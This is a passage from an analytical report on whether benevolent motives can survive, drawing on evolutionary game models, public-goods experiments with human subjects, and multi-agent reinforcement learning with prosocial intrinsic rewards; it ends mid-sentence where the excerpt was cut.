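Hamilton's rule predicts which acts will spread but not the motives behind them, since several motives could produce the same act. Alger and Weibull model competition among almost all possible preferences, assuming that agents can't see each other's motives but meet their own type more often than they would by chance. The stable preference in their model differs from what this report calls benevolence.

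Alger and Weibull call an agent *homo moralis* if it gives a weight of 1 − κ to its own payoff, given what its partner is expected to do, and a weight of κ to the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. The second part is a version of Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Alger and Weibull prove that, under certain conditions, the stable κ equals the degree of assortment. The stable agent is therefore selfish when there is no assortment, but selfish agents generally lose out when there is some and people's payoffs depend on each other.

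In the donation game such an agent behaves just like an altruist. Helping lowers its payoff by 1, and it imagines getting 3 back if everyone helped, so it helps when κ is above 1/3. But it isn't thinking about Ben, so by the definition used here it is no more benevolent than a selfish agent.

The two motives can lead to different choices in a stag hunt. Suppose everyone hunts hares for 7 each. A *homo moralis* compares 7 with 9κ, because it gives weight κ to the 9 it would get if everyone hunted stag. It switches to stag if κ is above 7/9. A benevolent agent considers what its partner will actually get, so it switches only if *w* is above 7. Kantian reasoning can therefore move a group out of a poor equilibrium in which mutual concern would leave it.

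Akdeniz and colleagues reject the reading that a rival motive would replace benevolence even where assortment makes kindness advantageous. They found that under Alger and Weibull's definition, a preference can count as stable without its payoffs being compared with a rival's. In their example, two people contribute effort to a shared project, and in some versions the larger effort counts for most. If agents can't randomise, those versions may have no equilibrium. Without an equilibrium there are no payoffs to compare, so the moral agent counts as stable by default.

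Akdeniz and colleagues then let agents randomise, and model the moral agent in two ways. In the first, it imagines its partner landing on the same effort as itself. Wherever it then behaves differently from an altruist, the altruist earns more and can invade. In the second, it imagines its partner using the same odds. No other type can then invade it, but every equilibrium among such agents is also an equilibrium among altruists whose *w* equals the degree of assortment. The converse fails because altruists can also settle on outcomes that moral agents would leave, such as hunting hares. This is still good evidence that assortment can support real concern for others as well as a Kantian substitute for it.

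### Motives that others can see

In the cases discussed so far, agents don't know what the others care about. If agents can see each other's motives, a motive can benefit the agent who has it by changing how others act.

Alger's review gives an example in which two people fish a lake. Each hour of fishing earns 10 minus the fisher's own hours and minus half the other's hours. Two selfish people each fish for 4 hours and earn 16. Suppose a spiteful newcomer gives the other's payoff a weight of −1/2. She fishes for about 4.5 hours, and her selfish partner, who knows she will, cuts back to about 3.9. She earns 16.02 and her partner earns 14.98. Almost all selfish people still meet each other and earn 16, so spite spreads, at least while it is rare. Two spiteful people who meet earn only 14.8 each.

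The same mechanism can favour benevolence. In a 1998 paper, Helmut Bester and Werner Güth found that altruism can be evolutionarily stable when each agent's effort benefits the other. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov later extended this result, finding that spite can be stable when effort harms the other. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarises this work.

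Changing one sign in the fishing example shows how altruism can raise the altruist's own payoff. Two people work on a joint project, and each hour earns a worker 10, minus her own hours, plus half her partner's hours. Two selfish partners earn 44.4 each. A benevolent worker puts in more hours than would maximize her own payoff if her partner's hours stayed fixed. This makes her partner's time more valuable, so her partner works longer too. Whether she gains overall depends on her *w*.

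| *w* of the benevolent agent | Earns when rare among the selfish | Earns among its own kind | A selfish newcomer earns among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 44.6 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| 1 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

In this game, agents with a *w* of 1/3 can invade a selfish population, and once they are common, a selfish newcomer does worse than they do. Fully impartial agents earn more among their own kind than the other two kinds do among theirs, but they can't invade a selfish population or keep selfish agents out of their own. Selection here stops well short of the greatest possible benevolence that Cumberland wanted.

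The result holds only if others know the agent's motives and respond to more effort with more effort of their own. The donation game doesn't meet the second condition, because a selfish Ben defects however much Anna cares about him. If he can see that she is an altruist, he expects to receive 3 and still gives nothing.

Visible motives can still help in the donation game if agents respond to them selectively. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that if agents meet at random but can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the donation game means mutual cooperation. For example, newcomers might enter a population of defectors, defecting against them but cooperating with each other. The newcomers get 0 from the defectors, as the defectors do among themselves, and 2 whenever they meet each other. They therefore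 never earn less than the defectors and sometimes earn more.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that when agents can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which in the donation game is mutual defection. Their results for fully visible and fully hidden preferences mostly hold when preferences are almost always visible or almost always hidden. However, even a very small chance of seeing another agent's preferences can destabilize a bad equilibrium, such as everyone hunting hares in the stag hunt.

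The newcomers who succeed in the donation game want to help only people who would help them. Someone who cared about everyone equally would keep helping the defectors and lose 1 unit of payoff each time.

### Faces that are hard to fake

Frank developed his argument at length in *Passions within Reason* (1988). People who feel sympathy and guilt will pass up chances to cheat, even safe ones. They lose what they could have gained each time, but if others can recognise these traits, they will choose such people as partners in ventures where cheating would be impossible to detect. Honest people can therefore benefit from their honesty, provided they didn't become honest to get that benefit.

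Frank offers an answer to the case of the stranger's purse that neither Hobbes nor Hume's knave considered. Nobody will ever learn that Anna kept the coins, but if she is the kind of person who would keep them, her manner may reveal this in other dealings, and people will be slower to trust her. A traveller would choose a woman who blushes when she lies to carry his purse, because he could tell if she were lying.

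The natural objection is that if a warm smile attracts partners, selfish people will learn to fake one, and once enough of them do, a smile will no longer be evidence of benevolence. Frank replies that emotional expression is partly involuntary. Many people can't blush or move certain facial muscles at will, so faking is difficult, though not impossible. He adds that checking a partner's sincerity takes effort, and he concludes that honest and dishonest people will coexist.

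Suppose a cooperator in the donation game gains 2 when paired with another cooperator and loses 1 when paired with a defector. She can give up 0.5 to study people until she finds a cooperator, which leaves her with 1.5. If she pairs without checking and a share *d* of the population are defectors, she expects 2 − 3*d*, so checking is worthwhile only when *d* is above 1/6. When defectors are scarcer than that, nobody checks and defectors prosper. Once they become more common, cooperators check and pair with each other, so defectors can only pair among themselves and earn nothing. The population settles at about one defector in six, so benevolent agents survive but never eliminate selfish ones.

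Gauthier, who read Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, had made a related argument that did not rely on emotions. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares a straightforward maximiser, who takes every profitable chance to cheat, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximisers would get 2 from each other and straightforward ones would get 0 from everyone. Gauthier concludes that a self-interested person has reason to become a constrained maximiser, and that this answers the Foole.

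He met the mimicry objection by supposing that people are "translucent", so that others can guess their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability *P*, and a straightforward one fools a constrained one with probability *Q*. In the donation game, if a share *s* of the population is constrained, being constrained pays better when

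*P*/*Q* > 1 + 1/(2*s*).

When half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as they are fooled. When only a tenth are, they must do so more than six times as often. Gauthier thought constrained maximisers would have good reason to get better at reading people, but cheats have just as good a reason to get better at hiding their intentions, and he does not show that constrained maximisers will stay ahead.

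Gauthier deliberately assumed that people take no interest in each other's interests, so his constrained maximiser isn't benevolent. Frank's honest people do have real feelings for others, which gives his reply to mimicry an advantage. Someone who adopts a policy because it benefits her could drop it when it stops doing so, but she can't turn off sympathy so easily. A selfish person who would like the benefits of sympathy also can't simply decide to feel it, so Frank's argument offers her little.

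### Whether partner choice is a form of enforcement

In all the cases where benevolence survives, its survival depends on something besides the benevolent agent's own motives, and a defender of Hobbes could argue that this plays the role of a sovereign. If people shun selfish agents, they penalize those agents for their character. Leaving is already the external sanction behind Telser's agreements, so it would be odd to count it as a sanction when someone breaks a promise but not when someone merely looks untrustworthy.

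On the other hand, Anna's partners aren't responding to anything she has done. An external sanction is a response to conduct, and if someone keeps a purse in secret, nobody else has any conduct to respond to. The prospect of being shunned doesn't explain what Anna does either. If she returns the purse because she cares about the stranger, she would return it on a desert island too, even if her ancestors' popularity explains how she came to care.

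Kinship isn't a form of enforcement, because it makes benevolence spread through who inherits the trait, without penalising anyone for lacking it. Suppose Anna meets Ben because he is her brother, and she becomes selfish tomorrow. Ben would still help her, and she would gain 1 by not helping him. Competition between groups isn't enforcement either, unless the groups also punish their own members. When a selfish group fails, its few altruists suffer even more than its selfish members.

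With partner choice, Anna's prospects would get worse as soon as people noticed the change, so others would be imposing a penalty that makes selfishness bad for her personally. It is fairest to count partner choice as external enforcement when explaining why benevolence survives in a population, but not when explaining why a benevolent person keeps her word. Hobbes would still be partly wrong, because nobody in Frank's world enforces cooperation by force or needs to catch anyone cheating, although honest people survive there only if others watch them closely enough.

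Alger leaves partner choice out of her framework and assumes that pairs form at random, which is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of motives. If motives are also hidden, a *w* of 1 towards everyone fails the invasion test in the donation game. Under other conditions, how much benevolence can survive depends on who meets whom and what they can see of each other. The benevolence that survives is usually narrower than Cumberland's, because selection favours people who care most about relatives or about those who would care about them in return.

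## Experiments with people

The evolutionary models give little reason to expect much benevolence towards strangers who can't see each other's motives. Economists measure how people treat such strangers by having volunteers play the public goods game for real money.

In a typical version, four people get 20 tokens each and privately decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. If only one player contributes, and she puts in all her tokens, she earns 8 and the others earn 28 each.

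A player loses 0.6 on each token she contributes and the other three players gain 1.2 in total, so she should contribute only if her *w* is above 1/2.

A single round is a poor test of this, because a player might choose generously by mistake or just to see what happens. So researchers repeat the game, often reshuffling the groups so that nobody can repay or punish anyone for an earlier choice. Someone whose *w* stays above 1/2 should contribute as much in the tenth round as in the first. If contributions fall, the players either were never that benevolent or became less so.

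Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran this game with 112 students for ten rounds. The 72 whose groups changed every round contributed an average of 3.7 tokens over the ten rounds and 1.9 in the last, when 75% of them contributed nothing. The other 40, who stayed in the same groups, contributed an average of 7.5 tokens over the ten rounds and 3.2 in the last. Contributions usually fall this way. In twelve earlier experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, people began by contributing 40% to 60% of their tokens, and 73% of them contributed nothing in the final round.

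These results suggest that few people value a stranger's earnings half as much as their own, or that few keep doing so for ten rounds. They don't show that most people are selfish, since a *w* of 0.4 would also be too low.

### Matching others, but not quite

*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) examines why contributions fall. In the experiment, 140 students in Zurich filled in a table saying how much they would contribute for each whole-number average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. Their answers could determine real payments, so they had a reason to be honest. The same students played ten ordinary rounds in changing groups, and in each round they said what they expected the others to contribute.

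In the tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Another 23% contributed nothing, no matter what the others did. 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and the remaining 10% fitted no pattern.

On average, a student offered about 1 token plus 0.425 of whatever the others contributed. If everyone follows that rule and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, a group that starts at 8 tokens drops to 4.4 in the next round, then to 2.8 and 2.1. The real decline was slower because people only partly adjusted their expectations after each round. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, contributions stayed at about 8 if everyone fully matched the others. When they gave every simulated player the same average rule, which removed outright free riders, contributions still fell almost as fast as with the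 real mixture of players until near the end. Free riders speed up the decline, but contributions fall to very little even without them when everyone gives a little less than they expect from the others.

Conditional cooperation may not be benevolence. A token brings the others 1.2 whether or not they have contributed, so someone who simply adds up payoffs should write either 20 in every row of the table or 0 in every row. At most 10% of people, those who fitted no pattern, could have written 20 throughout. Fehr and Gächter suggest that people strongly dislike being the "sucker" who contributes while others free ride, which is a concern about how they are treated rather than how others fare.

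But a benevolent person who cares about proportional gains and losses, as Xu and colleagues propose, would also fill in a schedule that rises with the others' contributions. If her *w* is 0.4, she contributes nothing when the other three contribute 5 each, about 4 when they contribute 10 each, and about 13 when they contribute 20 each. The average student would have given about 5 and 9.5 in the last two cases. Her contributions rise because when the others have given everything and she has given nothing, she is much richer than they are, so a token means less to her than to them. We can't tell from the tables alone whether people were being kind to those who had less or refusing to be exploited.

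### Learning what pays

Another explanation is that people contribute at first mostly because they misunderstand the game, rather than out of goodwill, and stop as they learn which choices earn them the most.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West tested whether people cooperate in order to help others in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (2013). Some participants decided how many coins to put into a "black box", which returned money according to a formula they weren't told. The returns came from a public goods game with other people in the session, but the participants didn't know that, so they can't have been trying to help anyone. They still contributed about as much as people playing the ordinary game. People contributed less in another version that made it clearer how contributions benefited the other players. When the returns were changed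 so that contributing everything earned a player the most, people still held some back, which seems to be due to confusion rather than kindness.

Equal contributions can have different causes. Someone who knows nothing about a box has good reason to try middling amounts, while someone who understands the project might choose a middling amount because she expects others to do the same. The comparison shows that people would contribute this much without any benevolence, but it doesn't show that the people in the ordinary game had none.

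Defenders of social preferences can also point to a 1988 experiment by the economist James Andreoni, in which contributions recovered when he unexpectedly restarted the game. Fischbacher and Gächter consider this inconsistent with pure learning, because people who have learned that keeping their tokens earns them more shouldn't forget it. Their own experiment also found no significant effect of experience. Participants in half the sessions filled in the tables before playing the ten rounds, and the rest filled them in afterwards. Eighteen people in the second group offered nothing in every row, compared with 14 in the first.

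Burton-Chellew has replied to both points. In 2016, he, Claire El Mouden and West showed that people divide into the same types, including conditional cooperators, when they know that their partners are computers. They also found that people who pass the usual comprehension questions may still misunderstand the game, so Fischbacher and Gächter can be less sure that their subjects understood it, even though they made everyone answer ten such questions correctly. In 2022, Burton-Chellew reported that the restart effect disappears when group members can't see each other's contributions, and that it persists when the partners are computers. He concluded that the effect comes from both strategy and confusion.

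The computer experiments are the hardest to explain by benevolence, since giving tokens to a computer doesn't benefit it. People may bring habits from ordinary life into the laboratory, and those habits might have begun in real concern for others. But in that case a rising schedule is evidence of the habit, and the concern needs separate evidence. Confusion probably accounts for a substantial part of early contributions, and these experiments don't establish how much of the rest is due to benevolence. However much it was, people who could rely only on each other's motives stopped contributing.

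### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter also had every group play ten rounds with a second stage, in which players saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce each other's earnings. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and took away everything. If one player keeps her 20 tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, and each of them gives her one point, her earnings drop from 44 tokens to 30.8, which is less than the 32 she would have earned by contributing.

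A selfish player never punishes a stranger, because punishing costs her tokens and she will probably not meet him again. So if everyone were selfish, the second stage would change nothing.

| | Average, all ten rounds | Average, last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing groups, no punishment** | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| **Changing groups, punishment** | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| **Fixed groups, no punishment** | 7.5 | 3.2 |
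| **Fixed groups, punishment** | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. Fehr and Gächter then repeated the experiment, arranging the groups so that nobody could meet the same person twice, and found much the same pattern of punishment and contributions as in the changing groups.

In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. By the last round, changing groups with punishment earned about 10% more than those without it, and fixed groups about 20% more, because players contributed more and rarely needed to punish.

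Contributions depended on the threat of punishment. In the sessions where punishment came first, contributions fell as soon as Fehr and Gächter removed it, and in the changing groups they declined from about 12 tokens to about 2. People had cooperated under threat for ten rounds without learning to cooperate when it was gone. Where punishment came second, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had been punished. Fehr and Gächter point out that a model in which people learn only from their own past earnings can't explain this jump. But selfish players who expected others to punish would also contribute more, so the jump is evidence that people anticipate anger, not that they are kind.

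The punishers' motives are also not obviously benevolent. In an early round, punishing a free rider might benefit the people he meets next, but people also punished in the last round, when it made two people poorer and nobody richer. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked a separate group of students to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 tokens when everyone else, including the student, had contributed between 14 and 18. The students rated their anger at 5.7 on average, on a scale where 7 was the angriest. An agent who only wanted others to do well would be a poor enforcer, as Bernheim and Stark argued about altruists in families.

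### Talking, and choosing the penalty

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this claim in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Groups of eight people invested tokens in a common-pool resource, which pays less the more people use it, like the lake that Anna and Ben fished. The researchers compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine each other, and groups that could do both.

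With large endowments, groups that could neither talk nor fine each other earned about 21% of the most the resource could have yielded. Groups that could talk between rounds earned about 73%, although nobody could enforce what they agreed. Groups that could fine each other but not talk earned about 37%, and only 9% after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt a system of fines earned the most, about 93%, or 90% after costs, since they had little need to fine anyone.

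Written promises had almost no effect in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. Ostrom's groups, by contrast, talked face to face, could discuss how much each person should invest, and stayed together. As Fehr and Gächter note, members could build up reputations and didn't know which round would be the last, so they had selfish reasons to keep their word. Ostrom's experiment is strong evidence that people can govern themselves without a sovereign, but weaker evidence that they can do so out of goodwill, because anyone who broke an agreement still had to face the people she had made it with.

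In these experiments the researchers usually decided which groups could punish, but in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) the players decided. The relevant chapter is based on a 2006 *Science* article by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. The 84 students played 30 rounds in groups of twelve. In each round, they chose between a community where members could reward and punish each other and one where they couldn't, then played the public goods game with the others in their group who had made the same choice. A punisher paid 1 to take 3 from someone else.

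At first only 37% of players chose the community with sanctions. The others had reason to be cautious, because free riders in that community earned 30.2 on average in the first round, compared with 49.7 for free riders in the other community. But from about the fifth round, people who contributed heavily under sanctions earned more than free riders in the other community, and players began to move. By the last round 93% had chosen sanctions, and they contributed 19.4 of their 20 tokens on average.

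When players moved from the community without sanctions to the one with them, 80% raised their contributions, and 27% went straight from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Of those who moved the other way, 71% cut their contributions. A person's *w* presumably doesn't change much from one round to the next, so most of this change must come from the setting.

A few people did have to behave unselfishly for the community to get started. In the first round, about 13% of all players both contributed heavily and paid to punish those who didn't. Most newcomers then copied them, although a selfish newcomer would have contributed and left the punishing to others. As cooperation spread there was less to punish, and by the end punishers' earnings were less than 2% below those of contributors who never punished. This bears on the invasion test, because a motive that lowers earnings can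 survive much more easily if its success shrinks the loss, though here it survived by making selfishness unprofitable. Rewards alone didn't sustain cooperation in a later experiment. When the only alternative was a community that could reward but not punish, contributions started fairly high and then declined.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five, the results met every criterion they had set in advance. In Oxford only 64% ended up choosing sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the earnings advantage was too small to be statistically significant. Unlike in the original experiment, more than half of players in every laboratory chose sanctions from the start. Gürerk gives the original study's final contribution in the community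 without sanctions as 0, while Lo Iacono and colleagues give it as 3.21, but both figures are far below the contribution under sanctions. The general result looks solid for European volunteers playing with these payoffs. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution against extending it to other cultures, or to cases where punishing costs more.

### Fines that make people worse

Even sanctions that work this well could weaken the benevolence they are meant to support. If so, a group that later lost its sanctions would be worse off than one that never had them.

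The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten nurseries in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the nurseries introduced a small fine for lateness, and late arrivals nearly doubled. When the nurseries dropped the fine, parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in place. One interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and that the fine turned the staff's extra time into a service they could buy.

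Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the nursery would refuse to keep their child. When the fine turned out to be small, they learned that they had nothing worse to expect. A purely selfish parent would then come late more often, and would continue after the fine ended because she still knew this. Data on late arrivals alone can't show which explanation is right, and ten nurseries in one city are a narrow basis for a general claim about human motives.

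Later evidence on displacement is mixed and comes mostly from other settings. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in 2012 and found that incentives often weaken people's social motives but sometimes strengthen them. The message an incentive conveys seems to matter. In a 2003 experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, investors entrusted money to partners and could sometimes threaten to fine them for returning too little. Partners returned less when threatened than when fines were impossible, and they returned most when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to.

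Fehr and Gächter's data allow a rough check on whether peer punishment does lasting damage. When fixed groups played without punishment, they contributed an average of 7.35 tokens if they had already played ten rounds with punishment and 7.6 if they hadn't. In the changing groups, the averages were about 3.4 and 4.5. Both differences are in the direction displacement predicts, but the first is tiny and the second comes from only three sessions. People in the lower-contributing groups had also had ten more rounds of practice, so either learning or resentment could explain the gap.

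### Earnings and happiness

Fehr and Gächter invited students by letter so that few of them would know each other, and paid them about $34 for two hours. This is a good way to separate motive from friendship and reputation, but Cumberland would have objected that he was thinking of people who feed, teach and protect one another over a lifetime. He would also have objected that ten rounds are too few for anyone to acquire a new character. The experiment can show whether the benevolence people already have survives disappointment, but not whether a different upbringing would have given them more.

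Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may be kinder in the laboratory, where generosity costs a few dollars, than they would be with their livelihoods at risk. But a student who would give up a great deal to save a stranger's life may see no point in making another student slightly richer.

Cumberland also claimed that benevolence makes people happy, but the experiments mostly measure what they earn. A player who contributes everything and earns 24 while a free rider earns 44 might still be the happier of the two. If so, she should be willing to keep contributing, but most people weren't. A defender of Cumberland could reply that people often misjudge what will make them happy. But then pursuing their own happiness won't lead them to benevolence, and they will need someone else to push them towards it.

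Fehr and Gächter asked about other people's anger, one of the natural punishments that Cumberland relied on. Students who imagined contributing 2 tokens while the others contributed between 14 and 18 expected the others to be very angry with them, at 6.3 out of 7. Students who imagined someone else free riding on them reported less anger, at 5.7. People who free ride therefore seem to know what their neighbours would think of them. Most students still kept their tokens in the rounds without punishment, where nobody could find out who had done so.

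## Reinforcement learning experiments with benevolence built into the reward

Designers of learning agents can set how much the agents care about others by adding an intrinsic reward to what they earn in the game, which experimenters can't do with human subjects. The agents still have to learn what to do by trial and error, so these experiments test whether benevolent motives produce cooperation in games too complicated to describe in a payoff table.

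### Three games

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) set out versions of two of the games mentioned earlier, *Clean Up* and *Commons Harvest* (or just *Harvest*), that later researchers have reused. In *Clean Up*, an agent earns 1 for each apple it eats. The apples depend on a clean river, but cleaning it earns nothing and takes the agent away from the orchard. Each episode starts with too much waste in the river for apples to grow, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned.

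In *Harvest*, an eaten apple has a 5% chance of growing back at each step if three or more apples remain nearby, 2% if two remain, 0.5% if one remains, and zero if none remain. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains a reward of 1, but the patch then stops producing apples for everyone.

Hughes and colleagues' versions of both games include a penalty beam. A hit reduces the reward of the agent that fires it by 1 and the reward of its target by 50. This is peer punishment, so cooperation that depends on the beam is not evidence that benevolence works without external sanctions.

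*Escape Room* is simpler. In the five-agent version, a door opens if at least three agents pull a lever in the same step. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point of reward, and each agent standing at the open door gains 10. The group's highest possible total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two stand at the door.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, confirmed with a standard learning algorithm that selfish independent learners do badly in all three games. In *Escape Room*, pulling the lever benefits only other agents, so the agents don't learn to pull it and the group earns about 0. In *Clean Up*, five selfish agents ate 248 apples per episode of 1,000 steps, while some groups with social motives ate more than 1,500. Cleaning brings no immediate reward, and whoever is in the orchard can eat the apples it later produces. In *Harvest*,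 seven selfish agents ate 211 apples, at step 46 on average, because they were stripping the map early in the episode.

### Three rewards and one decision

Researchers have mainly tried three kinds of intrinsic reward. Let *xᵢ* be an agent's own score, *xⱼ* another agent's score, *x̄* the average score of the others, and *N* the number of agents. The agent's total reward is its own extrinsic reward plus one of these terms:

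- others' average: α*x̄*
- fixed ratio: α(cos φ · *xᵢ* + sin φ · *x̄*)
- inequity aversion: −(α/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − (β/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0)

The first term is plain benevolence, averaged over the other agents. In the second, the angle φ sets the weight on the others' outcomes relative to the agent's own, with equal weight at 45°. Kevin McKee and colleagues used this idea from social psychology in a 2020 study of how a mixture of such preferences affects a group. The third term comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Its first part penalises an agent for being behind others, and its second part penalises it for being ahead.

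Suppose Anna is one of five agents in *Clean Up* and has done well so far. If she keeps eating, she will finish with 10 apples and the others with 4 each. If she cleans, she will finish with 7 and the others with 6 each. By cleaning, she gives up 3 apples and the others gain 8 in total.

| Anna's reward | Value of eating | Value of cleaning | She cleans when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 7 | never |
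| Others' average | 10 + 4α | 7 + 6α | α > 1.5 |
| Fixed ratio, 45° | 10 + 9.9α | 7 + 9.2α | never |
| Fixed ratio, 60° | 10 + 8.5α | 7 + 8.7α | α > 12.9 |
| Inequity aversion | 10 − 6β | 7 − β | β > 0.6 |

When an α of 1.5 is applied to the average of four others, each of them gets a *w* of 0.375. The fixed ratio is less effective here because it also raises the value of Anna's own apples. At 45°, she would have to lose 3 to raise the others' average by 2, and no α makes that worthwhile.

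Inequity aversion works only because Anna is ahead. Suppose instead that she has 4 apples and the others have 10 each. A dislike of being ahead now gives her no reason to clean, and a dislike of being behind discourages it, because cleaning would widen the gap. But if she has a beam, firing it at one of the others lowers her score to 3 and the target's to −40. With an α of 5 and a β of 0, the value she puts on the outcome rises from −26 to −23.25, so she fires, although it brings her no apples.

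Inequity aversion is therefore not benevolence as this report defines it. Even if Anna dislikes being ahead, she need not want the others to do well. She could also reduce her lead by throwing apples away, and she would do so if her β were above 1.

The table treats scores as final totals, but many of the experiments use running scores that fade over time, so the same apple counts again, by a smaller amount, at each later step. If 95% of a score carries over to the next step, one apple adds about 20 times its original value in total. A weight of 0.05 can therefore have a large effect, and we can't read the published values of α and β as values of *w*.

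### One prosocial agent

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) examines what a designer who controls only one agent could gain by making it care about its partner. The prosocial agent values its partner's reward as much as its own (*w* = 1).

The first experiments used a stag hunt in which two agents earn 2 each if they hunt together, an agent that forages earns 1 whatever its partner does, and an agent that hunts alone loses an amount that varied between experiments. When the loss was large, pairs of selfish learners tended to settle on foraging. Making even one agent prosocial made joint hunting more likely, and was almost as effective as making both prosocial. If a lone hunter loses 2, for example, a selfish agent needs to be 75% sure that its partner will hunt before it hunts too, while a prosocial agent needs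 to be only 37.5% sure. The prosocial agent therefore keeps hunting for longer, which gives its partner more chance to learn that hunting together earns more.

The prosocial agent can end up with more extrinsic reward than if it had been selfish. This supports Cumberland more than any result from the donation game, because the benevolent agent benefits even when its partner is selfish. But the benefit depends on the partner having a selfish reason to follow the prosocial agent's lead. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma, the partner may exploit the prosocial agent instead.

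The effect was also weaker in groups. When five agents were arranged in a star, with four playing only with the one in the centre, making that agent prosocial greatly improved the odds that everyone would hunt. When all five played with each other, a single prosocial agent made little difference. In another game, each of five agents chose how much effort to put into a project whose success depended on the lowest effort any of them made. The group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and success was worth a lot.

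Peysakhovich and Lerer then tried two-player games on a small grid, where the agents had to learn sequences of moves. In one, which they also call Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2 points. Making one agent prosocial helped here, because agents moving at random often come across mature plants and learn the value of waiting. It helped little in another game, where a stag chases the nearest agent and injures that agent unless both step on the stag together. Early in training, the chased agent was usually alone when it met the stag, so even a prosocial agent learned to run away. Benevolence changes what an agent would gain from cooperating, but the agent still has to cooperate by chance before it can learn to do so.

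### Sharing the work or punishing the shirkers

Hughes and colleagues tested the two parts of inequity aversion separately, in groups of five agents. They compare the dislike of getting more reward than others to guilt, and the dislike of getting less to envy.

In *Clean Up*, groups of five guilty agents did much better than selfish ones, and two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that was ahead soon learned that it could reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others. All the agents had the fining beam, but the guilty groups solved the problem without the losses that heavy fining causes. Their cooperation came from motive alone, though the motive was fairness, not benevolence. In *Harvest*, guilt brought only a small improvement, because who is ahead depends on which apples happen to be nearby and changes too quickly for the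 agents to learn restraint.

Envy had the opposite pattern. In *Harvest*, one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined agents that ate too fast, and they learned to hold back. The group ate many more apples but lost a huge part of the benefit to fines, much as Fehr and Gächter's groups earned less at first when they could punish. In *Clean Up*, envy didn't help, because fining an agent for eating doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it.

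So the result that needs only one unusual agent is also the one that relies on an external sanction, which the envious agent imposes on the other four. Its motive isn't kind either. In a separate two-player game where one agent had twice as many apples as the other, Hughes and colleagues gave the poorer agent a button that removed the richer one's apples. Envious agents pressed it although they gained nothing. In another game, guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own remaining apples.

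Hughes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that shows why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short run, defectors earn *d* and cooperators earn a smaller amount *c*. In a large group where a fraction *f* cooperates, the average is *d* − *f*(*d* − *c*), so a defector is ahead of it by *f*(*d* − *c*). If guilt costs her β times that lead, she prefers to cooperate only when

*f* > 1/β.

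With a β of 2, agents that feel guilt cooperate only if at least half the group is already cooperating. If selfish agents join and the fraction falls below half, the agents that feel guilt have less to feel guilty about and stop cooperating too.

Inequity aversion also works partly by correcting a fault in learning. The agents find it hard to connect what they do now with apples that appear or disappear much later. Guilt and envy impose a penalty as soon as someone gets ahead, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. A perfectly far-sighted agent would need only a reason to give up its own apples for others. These agents also needed an early warning, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the warning and how much from the reason to give up apples.

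### Altruism and fairness separately

Inequity aversion leaves open whether cooperation depends more on wanting others to do well or on wanting everyone to do equally well. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, varied the two separately. The paper has a 2022 conference date, although it appeared online in July 2026. An agent with return *S* and a partner with return *O* maximises

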